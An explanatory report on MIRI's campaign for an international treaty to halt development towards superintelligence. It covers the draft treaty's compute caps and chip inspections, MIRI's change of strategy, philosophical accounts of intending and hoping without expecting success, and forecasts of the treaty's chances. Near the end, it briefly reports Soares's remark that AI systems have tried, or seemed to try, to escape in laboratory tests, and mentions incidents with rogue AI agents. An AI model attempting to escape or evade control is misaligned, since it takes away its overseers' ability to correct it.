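# Campaigning for an AI treaty that is unlikely to succeed

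## Background: what the treaty campaign asks for and how its backers rate it

A halt treaty is an international agreement, with verification and enforcement, that would stop development towards superintelligence until developers know how to proceed safely. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. No halt treaty exists, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a former research group that now campaigns for one, published a full draft in November 2025.

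MIRI wants a halt because it thinks nobody is close to solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says its research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if someone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Many AI researchers think the danger is much smaller. The campaign is also unusual because its own backers think it will probably fail. They work on it anyway because they think every other plan is worse.

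### What the treaty would do

Training a frontier AI system takes thousands of specialised chips. These chips are expensive, most of them come from one designer (Nvidia) and one manufacturer (TSMC), and inspectors can count them, unlike software. MIRI's draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies on these facts.

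The treaty would limit training runs by size, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs while it trains a model. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and supervision, and anyone could do smaller runs without permission. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. GPT-4, from 2023, took more than 10²⁵, over ten times the limit. People could keep using the models they already have.

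A cap on computation would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one that needed about 80 times as much computation at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but allows narrow uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

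The United States and China would lead the agreement, and neither would trust the other to comply without verification. Member states would have to find their existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Research is harder to monitor, so the draft relies on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and ordinary intelligence work. According to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft, a state that tries to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and, in an emergency, a targeted cyber or military strike. A member could leave on twelve months' notice.

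The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. MIRI does not want the halt to last forever, and has said that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy.

### How MIRI came to campaign for it

For most of its history, MIRI worked on other plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, believing that greater intelligence would come with better morals. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and from about 2003 the organisation worked on alignment. It put little hope in a treaty during those years because, as MIRI explained in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the obstacles to passing and enforcing one were obvious and a technical solution looked much more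 promising.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the technical research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. A year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. His April 2022 post "Death with Dignity" was more pessimistic still. For two years or more, MIRI was looking for a plan and did not yet have a treaty campaign in prospect.

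In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* that called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, under an enforced international agreement. It was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* (2024). ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, well-known scientists were starting to publicly warn of extinction, and a US Senate forum on AI opened with a request for participants' probability of doom. MIRI had not expected such a friendly reception.

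MIRI's January 2024 strategy update formally made policy its top priority, above all an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Communications would support the policy work, and research would continue at a lower priority. MIRI explained that it had less hope of a technical solution in time and more hope in public outreach. As a fallback, it proposed that governments without the will for a moratorium build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical capacity to stop frontier AI development if they later decide to.

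MIRI's communications strategy followed in May 2024, under the heading "Shut it Down". Its goal was to convince the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide, and MIRI planned to make the case bluntly. Advisers had told its staff to be more diplomatic and save their credibility for smaller requests. The staff declined because they thought plenty of other groups were already doing that and only the full message could motivate such a large step. They wrote that persuading governments "will not be easy" but called it "the most viable path".

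### Two claims in one sentence

MIRI rated its own campaign most plainly near the end of the January 2024 update. It wrote that policy efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us", but that "all other plans we know of" seem even less likely to.

That sentence contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the plan will probably fail, as its own backers believe. The second, which this report calls the least-bad claim, is that the plan has a better chance than every known alternative, however low that chance is.

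Whether the treaty is unlikely to succeed and whether it is the best available plan are separate questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treaty has a 3% chance of preventing catastrophe and the next best plan has a 1% chance. The treaty is then unlikely to work but still the best plan available. If the other plan had a 10% chance instead, the treaty's chance would still be 3%, but it would no longer be the best plan, and MIRI's stated reason for backing it would no longer hold. MIRI already concedes that the treaty is unlikely to succeed, so a critic who shows only that has not answered the case for it.

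For the treaty to "save us", states would have to agree to it, the halt would have to hold, and researchers would have to use the time to make AI safe, so the treaty is less likely to save us than to be signed. MIRI also compares the treaty only with plans it knows of, which leaves open the possibility that somebody will think of a better one.

The low odds are less controversial than the ranking. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford and does not speak for the campaign, also sees little hope, at least for now, that the United States and China will agree on a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He wrote this in a *Foreign Affairs* article, which a Greek news site republished as *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026). The ranking is harder to defend, and the first recorded objection to it came from inside MIRI. In a footnote to the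 strategy update, Lisa Thiergart dissented from the overall choice. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and she expected more from influencing decision makers at the AI companies than from substantial regulation in the following one to three years.

### Feasible, likely, least-bad, last resort

Arguments about the treaty depend on a few words that are easy to confuse. A medical example helps to distinguish them.

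Three drugs have failed to stop a patient's disease. The operation for it requires two surgeons working together, and the only two who know how to do it can't stand each other.

The operation is *feasible* because the surgeons have the skill and equipment to do it if they tried. That stays true even if they never agree to enter the same operating theatre. Whether the operation is *likely* to save the patient depends on what the surgeons will actually do and on how the patient fares if they go ahead. Suppose the chance of all that going well is 5%. The operation is *least-bad* if every other option is worse, as is the case here, where a fourth drug would have a 1% chance of saving the patient.

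The operation is also a *last resort*, which the patient chooses because the preferred treatment, drugs, has failed. The operation itself did not improve while the drugs were failing. If the surgeons had settled their disagreement last week, or found a safer technique, the patient would have a different kind of reason to choose it.

A doctor who tells a patient only that an operation is feasible is telling the truth, but the patient may well conclude that the odds are decent.

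### How MIRI describes the treaty now

MIRI's more recent publications mostly discuss how feasible the proposal is and how it ranks against alternatives. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI: build an off switch and then probably halt, race ahead with a US national project, leave the companies mostly alone, or have countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage. They judged that every route except the off switch and halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of that paper calls the off switch and halt "the most viable path to avoid catastrophe" and says governments should start with the off switch if a halt is "not politically feasible at this time".

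A month later, the *Summary* of the draft treaty sketches steps by which the United States and China might reach "a feasible deal", beginning with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. MIRI answers the objection that states lack the political will by saying that this can be said of many policies until it suddenly stops being true. In MIRI's June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing*, Alana Horowitz Friedman and Rob Bensinger say the sample treaty is meant to show that "it's possible to enact a global halt".

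"Most viable" ranks the treaty against other options, and "possible to enact" concerns whether states could enact it if they tried. Neither phrase gives the odds of success. Scher and colleagues state in their abstract that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and the May 2026 *Summary* says that MIRI doesn't expect states to go straight to the draft. But neither of these two summaries repeats the January 2024 judgment that such efforts are very unlikely to succeed, so someone who read only them would have to guess how likely the treaty is.

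It is hard to tell whether MIRI's own estimate has changed since 2024. In autumn 2026, Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reported that Soares still puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50%, though he added, "I don't think it's inevitable." That figure allows for a chance of survival anywhere from slim to nearly even, and it covers every route to survival, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks the treaty is to succeed. The mood has improved, though. By early November 2026, MIRI was announcing on its updates page that "the global conversation on AI has begun", after a run of incidents with rogue AI agents and calls from AI company chiefs for a possible slowdown.

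### The other campaigners

Like MIRI, ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators in Britain and the United States, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, presents a ban as something "we can" do. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, goes further in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 opinion piece for the British radio station LBC. He calls a worldwide prohibition "the only way" to prevent the threat and sees growing political momentum behind one. As evidence, he cites a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, which would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to champion an international ban, and similar legislation that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced in the United States.

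PauseAI, a grassroots movement that began in 2023, organises volunteers and street protests to demand an international pause. MIRI decided in 2024 to leave that kind of work to others, though it advertised a march in San Francisco in its June 2026 newsletter.

Someone who calls a treaty "the only way" is claiming that it is necessary, however likely or unlikely it is. Miotti's supporters and MIRI's could therefore want the same agreement while holding very different views of its chances. MIRI is the useful case to examine because it has put its low expectations in writing.

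Anyone deciding whether to join, fund or believe such a campaign faces three questions. The first is what a person would have to believe about AI and the other plans for it to be reasonable to work on something that will probably fail. The second is whether "feasible" describes the treaty accurately or makes a last resort sound more promising than it is. The third is whether campaigners who expect to lose have to say so to the people they ask for help.

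## What a campaigner has to believe

There are four plausible views of what someone must believe to join an AI treaty campaign that its own leaders expect to lose. They might have to believe that governments will probably agree to a treaty that works, or only that such a treaty is achievable, however unlikely. They might have to believe that a treaty is the least bad of the known options. Or it might be enough to believe that governments ought to agree to a treaty, whether or not they will.

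MIRI works hard for an AI treaty and predicts that it won't happen. That seems strange, so most people would probably start with the most demanding answer, that a campaigner has to expect success. If that were true, MIRI's staff would have to be either insincere or confused.

### Intending without expecting to succeed

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person can intend to do something without believing that they will do it. Paul Grice thought not. *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* (Speaks, 2004) gives his example, in which a man tells a friend that he intends to go to a party tomorrow night. She says she will see him there, and he replies that he may not go. The reply seems odd, as she had understood him to mean that he would be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes that this oddness is easy to explain if intending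 to do something involves believing that you will.

On Grice's view, MIRI's staff can want a treaty and work for one, but they can't strictly intend to prevent a catastrophe with it. Being more determined wouldn't change this. Grice thought that believing you will succeed merely because you have decided to is "licensed wishful thinking". People should instead predict what they will do from what they have decided and what they know about their own abilities. Although a campaigner's determination is good evidence that she will still be campaigning next year, it is poor evidence about what the American and Chinese governments will do.

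Donald Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He doubts that all ten will be legible. If they are, he has made them intentionally, because that was what he was trying to do, even though he didn't believe he would succeed. Schwenkler's *Intention as Belief* repeats a similar case from Michael Bratman, in which a woman intends to stop at a bookstore on her way home from work but doesn't believe that she will. In Bratman's version, she knows she is absent-minded.

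Some philosophers reject these examples. Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that an intention is simply a belief that one will do something, based on one's reasons for doing it. Others say that the copier does know he is making ten copies, because "he is making ten copies" can be true of a man who goes on to fail, just as "she is crossing the road" can be true of a woman who never reaches the other side. Campaigners often use sentences like this. "We are building an international coalition" can be true when the coalition has hardly any members, and the listener learns nothing from it about the odds of success.

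Bratman replaces Grice's condition with a weaker one, that a rational person's intentions must fit together into a plan consistent with their beliefs. Someone can therefore doubt that they will succeed and still rationally intend to, but they can't rationally intend what they flatly believe won't happen. A campaigner who gives a treaty a 3% chance can treat the question as open and plan to win, unlike one who has concluded that governments will never sign.

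The line between "very unlikely" and "won't" is blurry, though. Most people who buy a lottery ticket would say that it won't win. To get round this problem, Richard Holton (2009) suggests in *Velleman on Intention* that if belief comes in degrees, perhaps intention does too. Someone whose drive is blocked by a fallen tree might start trying to lever it aside, but keep a saw and a contractor's phone number to hand. They partly intend each method, even though they could never use all of them. Summarising the argument in his *Bibliography*, Holton concludes that the main links between intention and belief are "normative and not essential", so someone who breaks them may be unreasonable but still has an intention.

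MIRI's strategy resembles the plan for the tree, since it aims for a treaty and has an off switch as its fallback. Critics of Holton think partial intention is an unnecessary concept because an ordinary intention to try would cover such cases. The difference matters little for a campaigner, because neither view requires them to expect success.

### Trying needs less than intending

Bratman's best-known example, from *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), separates trying from intending. Speaks sets it out in detail. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and wants to hit one of the two targets. The games are linked so that hitting both targets would shut them down and he would lose. But the targets are so hard to hit that his best chance of hitting one is to shoot at both. He can't rationally intend to hit both, and since he treats them alike, he doesn't intend to hit either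 one in particular. He is plainly trying to hit each of them, though, and if he hits one, he will have done it on purpose.

People who worry about AI often spread their efforts in the same way. A donor might fund both the treaty campaign and safety research at a company whose next training run the treaty would forbid. She supports both because each is unlikely to succeed, not because she is planning for both to succeed.

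One objection to saying that such people intend only to try is that someone who tried and failed would then have done everything they intended, which sounds wrong. MIRI wouldn't consider ten years of lobbying without a treaty a success. The objection is fair, but it is about the goal of the effort. A campaigner can aim at a treaty, and judge herself by whether one is reached, while claiming only that she is trying.

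Trying to achieve something requires some belief that you might succeed. Speaks discusses a demonstrator who joins a march to influence public opinion while believing that marches never influence it. He argues that, to the extent that the demonstrator really believes this, they don't intend to influence public opinion. They may be there to support their friends. Similarly, someone who thinks a treaty has no chance can go to a PauseAI protest, but it is hard to see how they could be trying to get a treaty. Someone who gives a treaty a 1% chance can be trying to get one, provided they think the protest might help.

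"We are trying to get a treaty" is true if the speakers are making a real effort and think it has some chance of helping. "We will get a treaty" can be a forecast, which needs evidence that governments will probably sign, or an expression of resolve. When a football captain says before a match that his team will win, he is expressing resolve, and few people would accuse him of getting the odds wrong. A donor who hears "We will get a treaty" at a fundraiser may not be able to tell which the speaker means.

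### Hope and resolve

Hoping for something requires even less belief than intending to do it. On the standard philosophical account, to hope for something is to want it and to believe it is possible but not certain. As Speaks points out, people can rationally hope for something they believe won't happen. On this account, a campaigner who puts the chance of a treaty at one in a thousand can still hope for one.

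The standard account of hope seems to leave something out. Two campaigners might want a treaty equally and both give it a 2% chance, yet one is hopeful and the other despairs. Luc Bovens thinks the hopeful one also spends time imagining what it would be like to get the treaty. Philip Pettit thinks she acts as if the treaty were more likely than her evidence suggests, so that each piece of bad news doesn't disrupt her work. Adrienne Martin thinks only the hopeful one considers a 2% chance good enough to justify letting her desire for a treaty guide her plans and feelings.

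Pettit's kind of hope, which involves acting as if the odds were better than they are, is the riskiest for a campaign. A volunteer who ignores a bad week in Congress will probably do better work. But a director who sets budgets as if a treaty were likely might neglect the off switch, and might start telling donors that a treaty is likely. Bovens and Martin describe ways to hope without acting on inflated odds.

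Berislav Marušić argues that a person can sometimes reasonably believe they will succeed even though their evidence says they will probably fail. For example, a smoker might resolve to quit. Most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good, and she has no special reason to think she is different. Her resolution hardly seems serious if she believes the statistics, but believing she will succeed goes against the evidence. Marušić answers that whether she smokes is up to her, so she can settle it by deciding and doesn't have to predict it as a doctor would. If she has good reasons to quit, she can believe that she will.

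Many philosophers reply that the failures of other smokers are still evidence about her, even after she decides to quit. But even if Marušić is right, his argument doesn't extend to the treaty, because the campaigner doesn't control whether states sign. She has to predict that, like anyone else. She can resolve to keep campaigning for ten years, and perhaps believe that she will, even if most people in her position burn out after two. The word "we" can obscure this limit. "We can ban superintelligence" is plausible if "we" means humanity, or the governments of the major powers, but no campaign group can decide for either.

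### Achievable, and better than the alternatives

A campaigner seeking a treaty has to believe that one is achievable, because lobbying for a ban that inspectors could never enforce would be pointless. But many agreements are achievable without being worth giving up a career to campaign for. Governments could, for example, agree that every country will drive on the left.

The claim that a treaty is the least bad plan comes closer to justifying the work, because anyone about to give years or a large sum of money to the campaign has to compare the treaty with other ways of reducing the same danger. But the claim is about which plan is best for the whole world, while a recruit is choosing what to do with one career. Suppose a treaty is humanity's best plan, but the campaign already has more lobbyists than there are legislators willing to meet them. One more lobbyist would add almost nothing,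 and a recruit with a talent for mathematics might do more good in alignment research.

Someone can also do the most good by joining the campaign without believing that the treaty is the best plan. A retired arms-control negotiator might rank it second among the plans she knows of, but few people have her experience and the campaign needs it. A recruit has to judge how much their own effort would change the chance of a good outcome, compared with the same effort elsewhere. Their ranking of the plans is only part of the evidence for that judgment.

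People who give less have less to work out. Someone can sign a petition for a treaty without ranking it against anything.

### Saying what ought to be done

Yudkowsky has come close to the view that a campaigner need only believe that a treaty ought to happen. In March 2023, the day after *TIME* published his article calling for a moratorium, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that governments probably wouldn't adopt such a treaty and asked why he had written it. Yudkowsky answered that he had also thought adoption very unlikely and had assumed that the idea had no popular support, but his friends kept telling him that people outside the tech industry were open to it. He said that it seemed foolish and lacking in dignity "to not even try to say what ought to be done", and that he had no cleverer purpose.

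His friends had not made him an optimist, and later in the interview he said he thought everyone was going to die. He also didn't think a halt would be enough by itself. He didn't expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, and his main hope for the extra time was that scientists might find ways to make people more intelligent, which he called one of several "Hail Mary passes". He still thought it made sense to say out loud what people would do on a saner planet.

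Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so it makes no sense to say that governments ought to do something impossible. On that view, anyone who says that governments ought to halt AI development is committed to thinking that a halt is achievable. A campaigner also needs some reason to think that calling for a halt won't backfire. Patel worried that a call to stop in 2023 would look like crying wolf, because the systems of the time weren't yet dangerous, and asked why Yudkowsky didn't wait for something like GPT-6. Yudkowsky, who also distrusted clever political timing, replied that a stop might be harder by then, because companies would have built AI into everything and more efficient algorithms would leave less time before a dangerous system arrived, even under a limit on computation.

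Believing that something ought to be done justifies little more than saying so. An article takes a few days to write, and reports from Yudkowsky's friends gave him some reason to think that people would listen. When MIRI made policy its top priority ten months later, it committed most of the organisation, and it defended the decision by comparing the treaty with other plans.

### "Death with Dignity" and the log odds of survival

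When Yudkowsky told Patel that silence would lack dignity, he was using a word he had given a special meaning a year earlier. On 1 April 2022 he published a post on the forum LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people working on the problem should aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

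Because of the date, readers wanted to know how much of the post was a joke. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. He said the title was a joke, since neither a high probability of doom nor a way of thinking about it is a strategy. The last answer in the post, where Yudkowsky pretends the whole thing was an April Fool's joke, was also a joke. The rest gave Yudkowsky's honest views, though he didn't mean the "0%" chance of survival literally. Bensinger added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and didn't require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook. In a survey he had run a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who replied gave chances of doom ranging from 66% to 98%.

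Yudkowsky defined dignity mathematically, measuring it in the log odds of humanity's survival. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the chance of survival is 1%, the odds are 1 to 99, and doubling them to 2 to 99 raises the chance to about 2%. If the chance is 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and doubling them to 2 to 1 raises the chance to about 67%.

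On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. A project that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2% therefore earns as much dignity as one that raises it from 50% to 67%. Going from 1% to 50% takes about 6.6 doublings.

Yudkowsky wanted a goal that would keep people working when success looked remote. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives may see little point in raising the chance from 1% to 2%, but someone whose goal is to double that chance has made definite progress. A short commentary, *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, describes this as changing your goal instead of your beliefs. People could also keep going by persuading themselves that survival was likely, but a false belief tends to cause errors in their other beliefs, which lead to bad decisions.

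However, log odds can mislead people who use them to choose between risky plans. One reader of the post compared a plan that gives a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to leave the chance at 0.1% or 1%. The gamble is better because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log odds equal those of a flat chance of about 0.32%, so someone maximising average dignity would choose the flat 0.5% instead.

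Yudkowsky measured progress in log odds of survival, which count every doubling of the odds equally, but he doesn't seem to have used them to decide how hard to work. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, and that he was now trying a little less hard. This makes sense for someone who cares about the probability itself, because doubling the odds adds about 17 percentage points to a 50% chance of survival but only about one to a 1% chance.

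Yudkowsky mainly warned against pretending that a plan will work because everyone will die if it fails. He said that people who think this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. A campaigner might assume that China will sign, that inspectors will find all the chips and that researchers will solve alignment during the halt. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true given the ones before it, she is planning for a scenario with less than a 1% chance of happening.

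Yudkowsky wrote in the post that even if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. The post did not propose a treaty, but a halt that bound every company would remove that particular problem.

### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. He objected to calling this "dying with dignity", a phrase he found depressing and that made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting.

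Ladish preferred a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, "play to your outs". Outs are the cards that could still win the game for a player who is far behind. A good player knows they will probably lose, but works out what their outs are and plays so as to be ready if one turns up, because limiting the damage would only delay defeat. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a different mindset, and he wanted to keep the hope that Yudkowsky had told people not to rely on. "Hope and long odds aren't mutually exclusive", he wrote, which the standard account of hope also implies.

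Ladish saw that his phrase might encourage people to bet on whichever unlikely event they found most comforting. He distinguished comforting assumptions from things that have to happen for humanity to survive. Any successful plan probably needs several things to go right, and he thought it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others seem unlikely to happen in time. By this test, a lawyer can draft inspection rules for a treaty that no government yet supports, since the treaty would need them. But she would make the mistake that worried Yudkowsky if she then opposed an off switch because she was sure the treaty would make it unnecessary.

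Which phrase works better probably depends on the person. Neither changes the odds, and someone who finds both gloomy or silly can campaign well without either.

### Which acts need which beliefs

The beliefs a campaigner needs depend on what she is doing. If she says publicly that governments should agree to a halt, she has to believe that they should and that they could, and have some reason to think that saying so won't make things worse. She can believe all this and still expect governments to ignore her. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article meets this standard.

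Someone campaigning for a treaty has to believe that her efforts might make one more likely. If she is going to spend years on it, she should think that they would do more good there than anywhere else she could reasonably direct them, but even then she doesn't have to expect to win.

A campaigner needs more justification to recruit someone than to join the campaign herself, because the other person will act on her judgement. Before she tells a young engineer to leave alignment research for the campaign, she needs grounds for thinking that this engineer would do more good by moving. Her own hope isn't enough, since the engineer may not share it. Nor is it enough that moving was right for her, since the engineer may be much better at research and worse at lobbying than she is.

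Promising something requires the most confidence that it will happen. A campaign can promise to publish a draft treaty, meet fifty legislators or spend a donation on lobbying, because it can expect to do these things, and donors can complain if it doesn't. It can also promise to try to get a treaty, and keep that promise even if no government ever signs. But if it promises a treaty, it is promising that governments it doesn't control will do something it doesn't expect them to do.

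## Estimating the treaty's chances

MIRI wrote that its policy work seemed "very unlikely" to save us, but gave no number. On the official scale that American intelligence analysts use for such phrases, "very unlikely" means a chance between 5% and 20%. Many other people would use it for 1%. A donor might reasonably fund a plan with a 20% chance of success but turn it down if the chance were 1%.

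An estimate also needs an event and a deadline. Whether the United States and China sign MIRI's draft by the end of 2028 depends mostly on Donald Trump, who has about two years left in office. An enforced limit on training by 2040 is more likely, because governments will have changed several times by then, but it would be useless if someone had already built superintelligence in 2032. Nate Soares said in the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025) that superintelligence could arrive that same year or take ten years, and probably wouldn't take twenty.

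### Published forecasts

Few people have published odds for a halt treaty. The closest thing to a direct forecast comes from a play-money prediction market, whose users gave a 23% chance that governments would announce an enforced international moratorium on frontier AI before 2034. That is higher than "very unlikely" would suggest to most readers, but a moratorium would count even if its threshold were far above the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's treaty. Users also lose very little by being wrong, because they bet play money and the outcome is years away.

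Other forecasts are about companies. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether any of the three would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5%. A play-money market on the same question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, stood at 12% at one point and 4% at another. The higher price is nearly five times the Metaculus estimate.

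Small changes in wording matter just as much. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) was about rival companies jointly committing to constrain their AI's capabilities, also before 2026. Its 58 forecasters gave that a 10% chance, four times the chance they gave to a single company pausing. A promise to "constrain" capabilities is vaguer than a pause and easier to make, even though three rivals would have to agree to it.

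These forecasts are also dated. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that his company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. One delayed model probably wouldn't have counted as a pause on all large runs, but it is a step toward an outcome that the Metaculus forecasters thought remote. An estimate for a treaty from the same period may be just as outdated.

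Several people who know the subject are less hopeful than the play-money market, though they give no numbers. Trager sees little hope of a binding treaty for now. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September's US-China summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". This is both a prediction and a preference, and a halt would badly damage the company he runs.

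### What the precedents are worth

Forecasters often start by asking how frequently similar things have happened. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, listed some possible precedents in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025). The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals. Most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and most have banned biological and chemical ones. The Montreal Protocol phased out the CFCs that were destroying the ozone layer.

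A list of successes doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Scher used the precedents to show that a treaty isn't a crazy idea. He didn't claim a success rate, and he told his audience not to conclude that a treaty would be easy.

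Scher also named several ways in which AI is harder to govern by treaty. Private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. Few people think of AI as a weapon, and the qualities that make it dangerous also make it useful. The market for CFCs was worth around $10 billion when countries agreed to ban them, while Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion when Scher spoke. The comparison is loose, since one figure is the size of a market and the other is a company's market value, but the difference is still very large.

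In one respect, an AI treaty would be easier to reach than a nuclear one, because a country that builds a misaligned superintelligence dies along with its enemies instead of gaining an advantage over them. This helps only if governments believe it. The precedents suggest that a halt treaty is possible but would be harder to reach than most of the agreements on Scher's list. A forecaster can't use them to decide whether the chance is 2% or 10%.

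### One number can hide two different worlds

It may be easier to estimate the parts. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a major AI disaster that leaves governments time to act. If it happens, there is a 15% chance that they agree to a halt treaty. If it doesn't, the chance is 1%. All three numbers are invented, and together they give

0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.045 + 0.007 = 0.052

or about 5%. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the world with a disaster.

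A second forecaster might also say 5%, but think the chance is the same whether or not there is a disaster. The first forecaster will raise his estimate to 15% if a disaster happens and lower it towards 1% if the years pass without one, while hers will stay at 5%. They would also campaign differently. He gains most from raising the chance of a treaty after a disaster, because doubling it from 15% to 30% takes his overall estimate to almost 10%, while doubling the 1% chance without a disaster takes it only to about 6%. She would put most of her effort into winning a treaty without a disaster, because she thinks there probably won't be one and that a treaty is equally likely either way.

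The parts are guesses too. Someone gloomier might put the chance of such a disaster at 15%, of a treaty after it at 5%, and of a treaty without it at 0.2%, for a total of 0.9%. Someone more hopeful might choose 50%, 40% and 5%, for a total of 22.5%. Neither is obviously unreasonable. Splitting up the estimate shows that the 15% is the guess that matters most, but the total is still imprecise.

That number depends on the disaster, which has to be bad enough to frighten governments, clearly the fault of AI, and survivable. Soares told Bateman that people might recover from some early losses of control, but that beyond a certain level of capability "there's no coming back". He pointed out that AI systems had already tried, or seemed to try, to escape in laboratory tests, and that nobody had stopped because of it.

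A disaster could even make a treaty less likely. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, a government that thought this way might well speed up AI development. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti of ControlAI urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", so he is asking for the 1% outcome in the example.

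A treaty also has to work once states have signed it. If a signed treaty had a 50% chance of lasting long enough, and researchers then had a 50% chance of solving alignment in the extra time, the 5% chance of getting a treaty would become about a 1.3% chance of the treaty preventing a catastrophe. A campaigner should therefore say which of these chances she is estimating.

### Evidence since October 2025

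Proposals to ban superintelligence have gained supporters quickly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement shows direct support for a halt, although its signatories can't bind any government.

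On 23 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and his allies in Congress unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that companies would have to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators set safety requirements, and executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A permanent ban is stricter than MIRI's proposed halt, which would end once developers knew how to proceed safely. But Trump could veto the bill, and an American law wouldn't stop anyone in China from developing superintelligence.

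People inside the industry have also sounded alarmed, without necessarily asking for a halt. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that on 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. He wanted companies to act differently, and said he strongly believed they could build technology that leads to a good future for humanity. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded to his warning by calling for an urgent pause and a ban.

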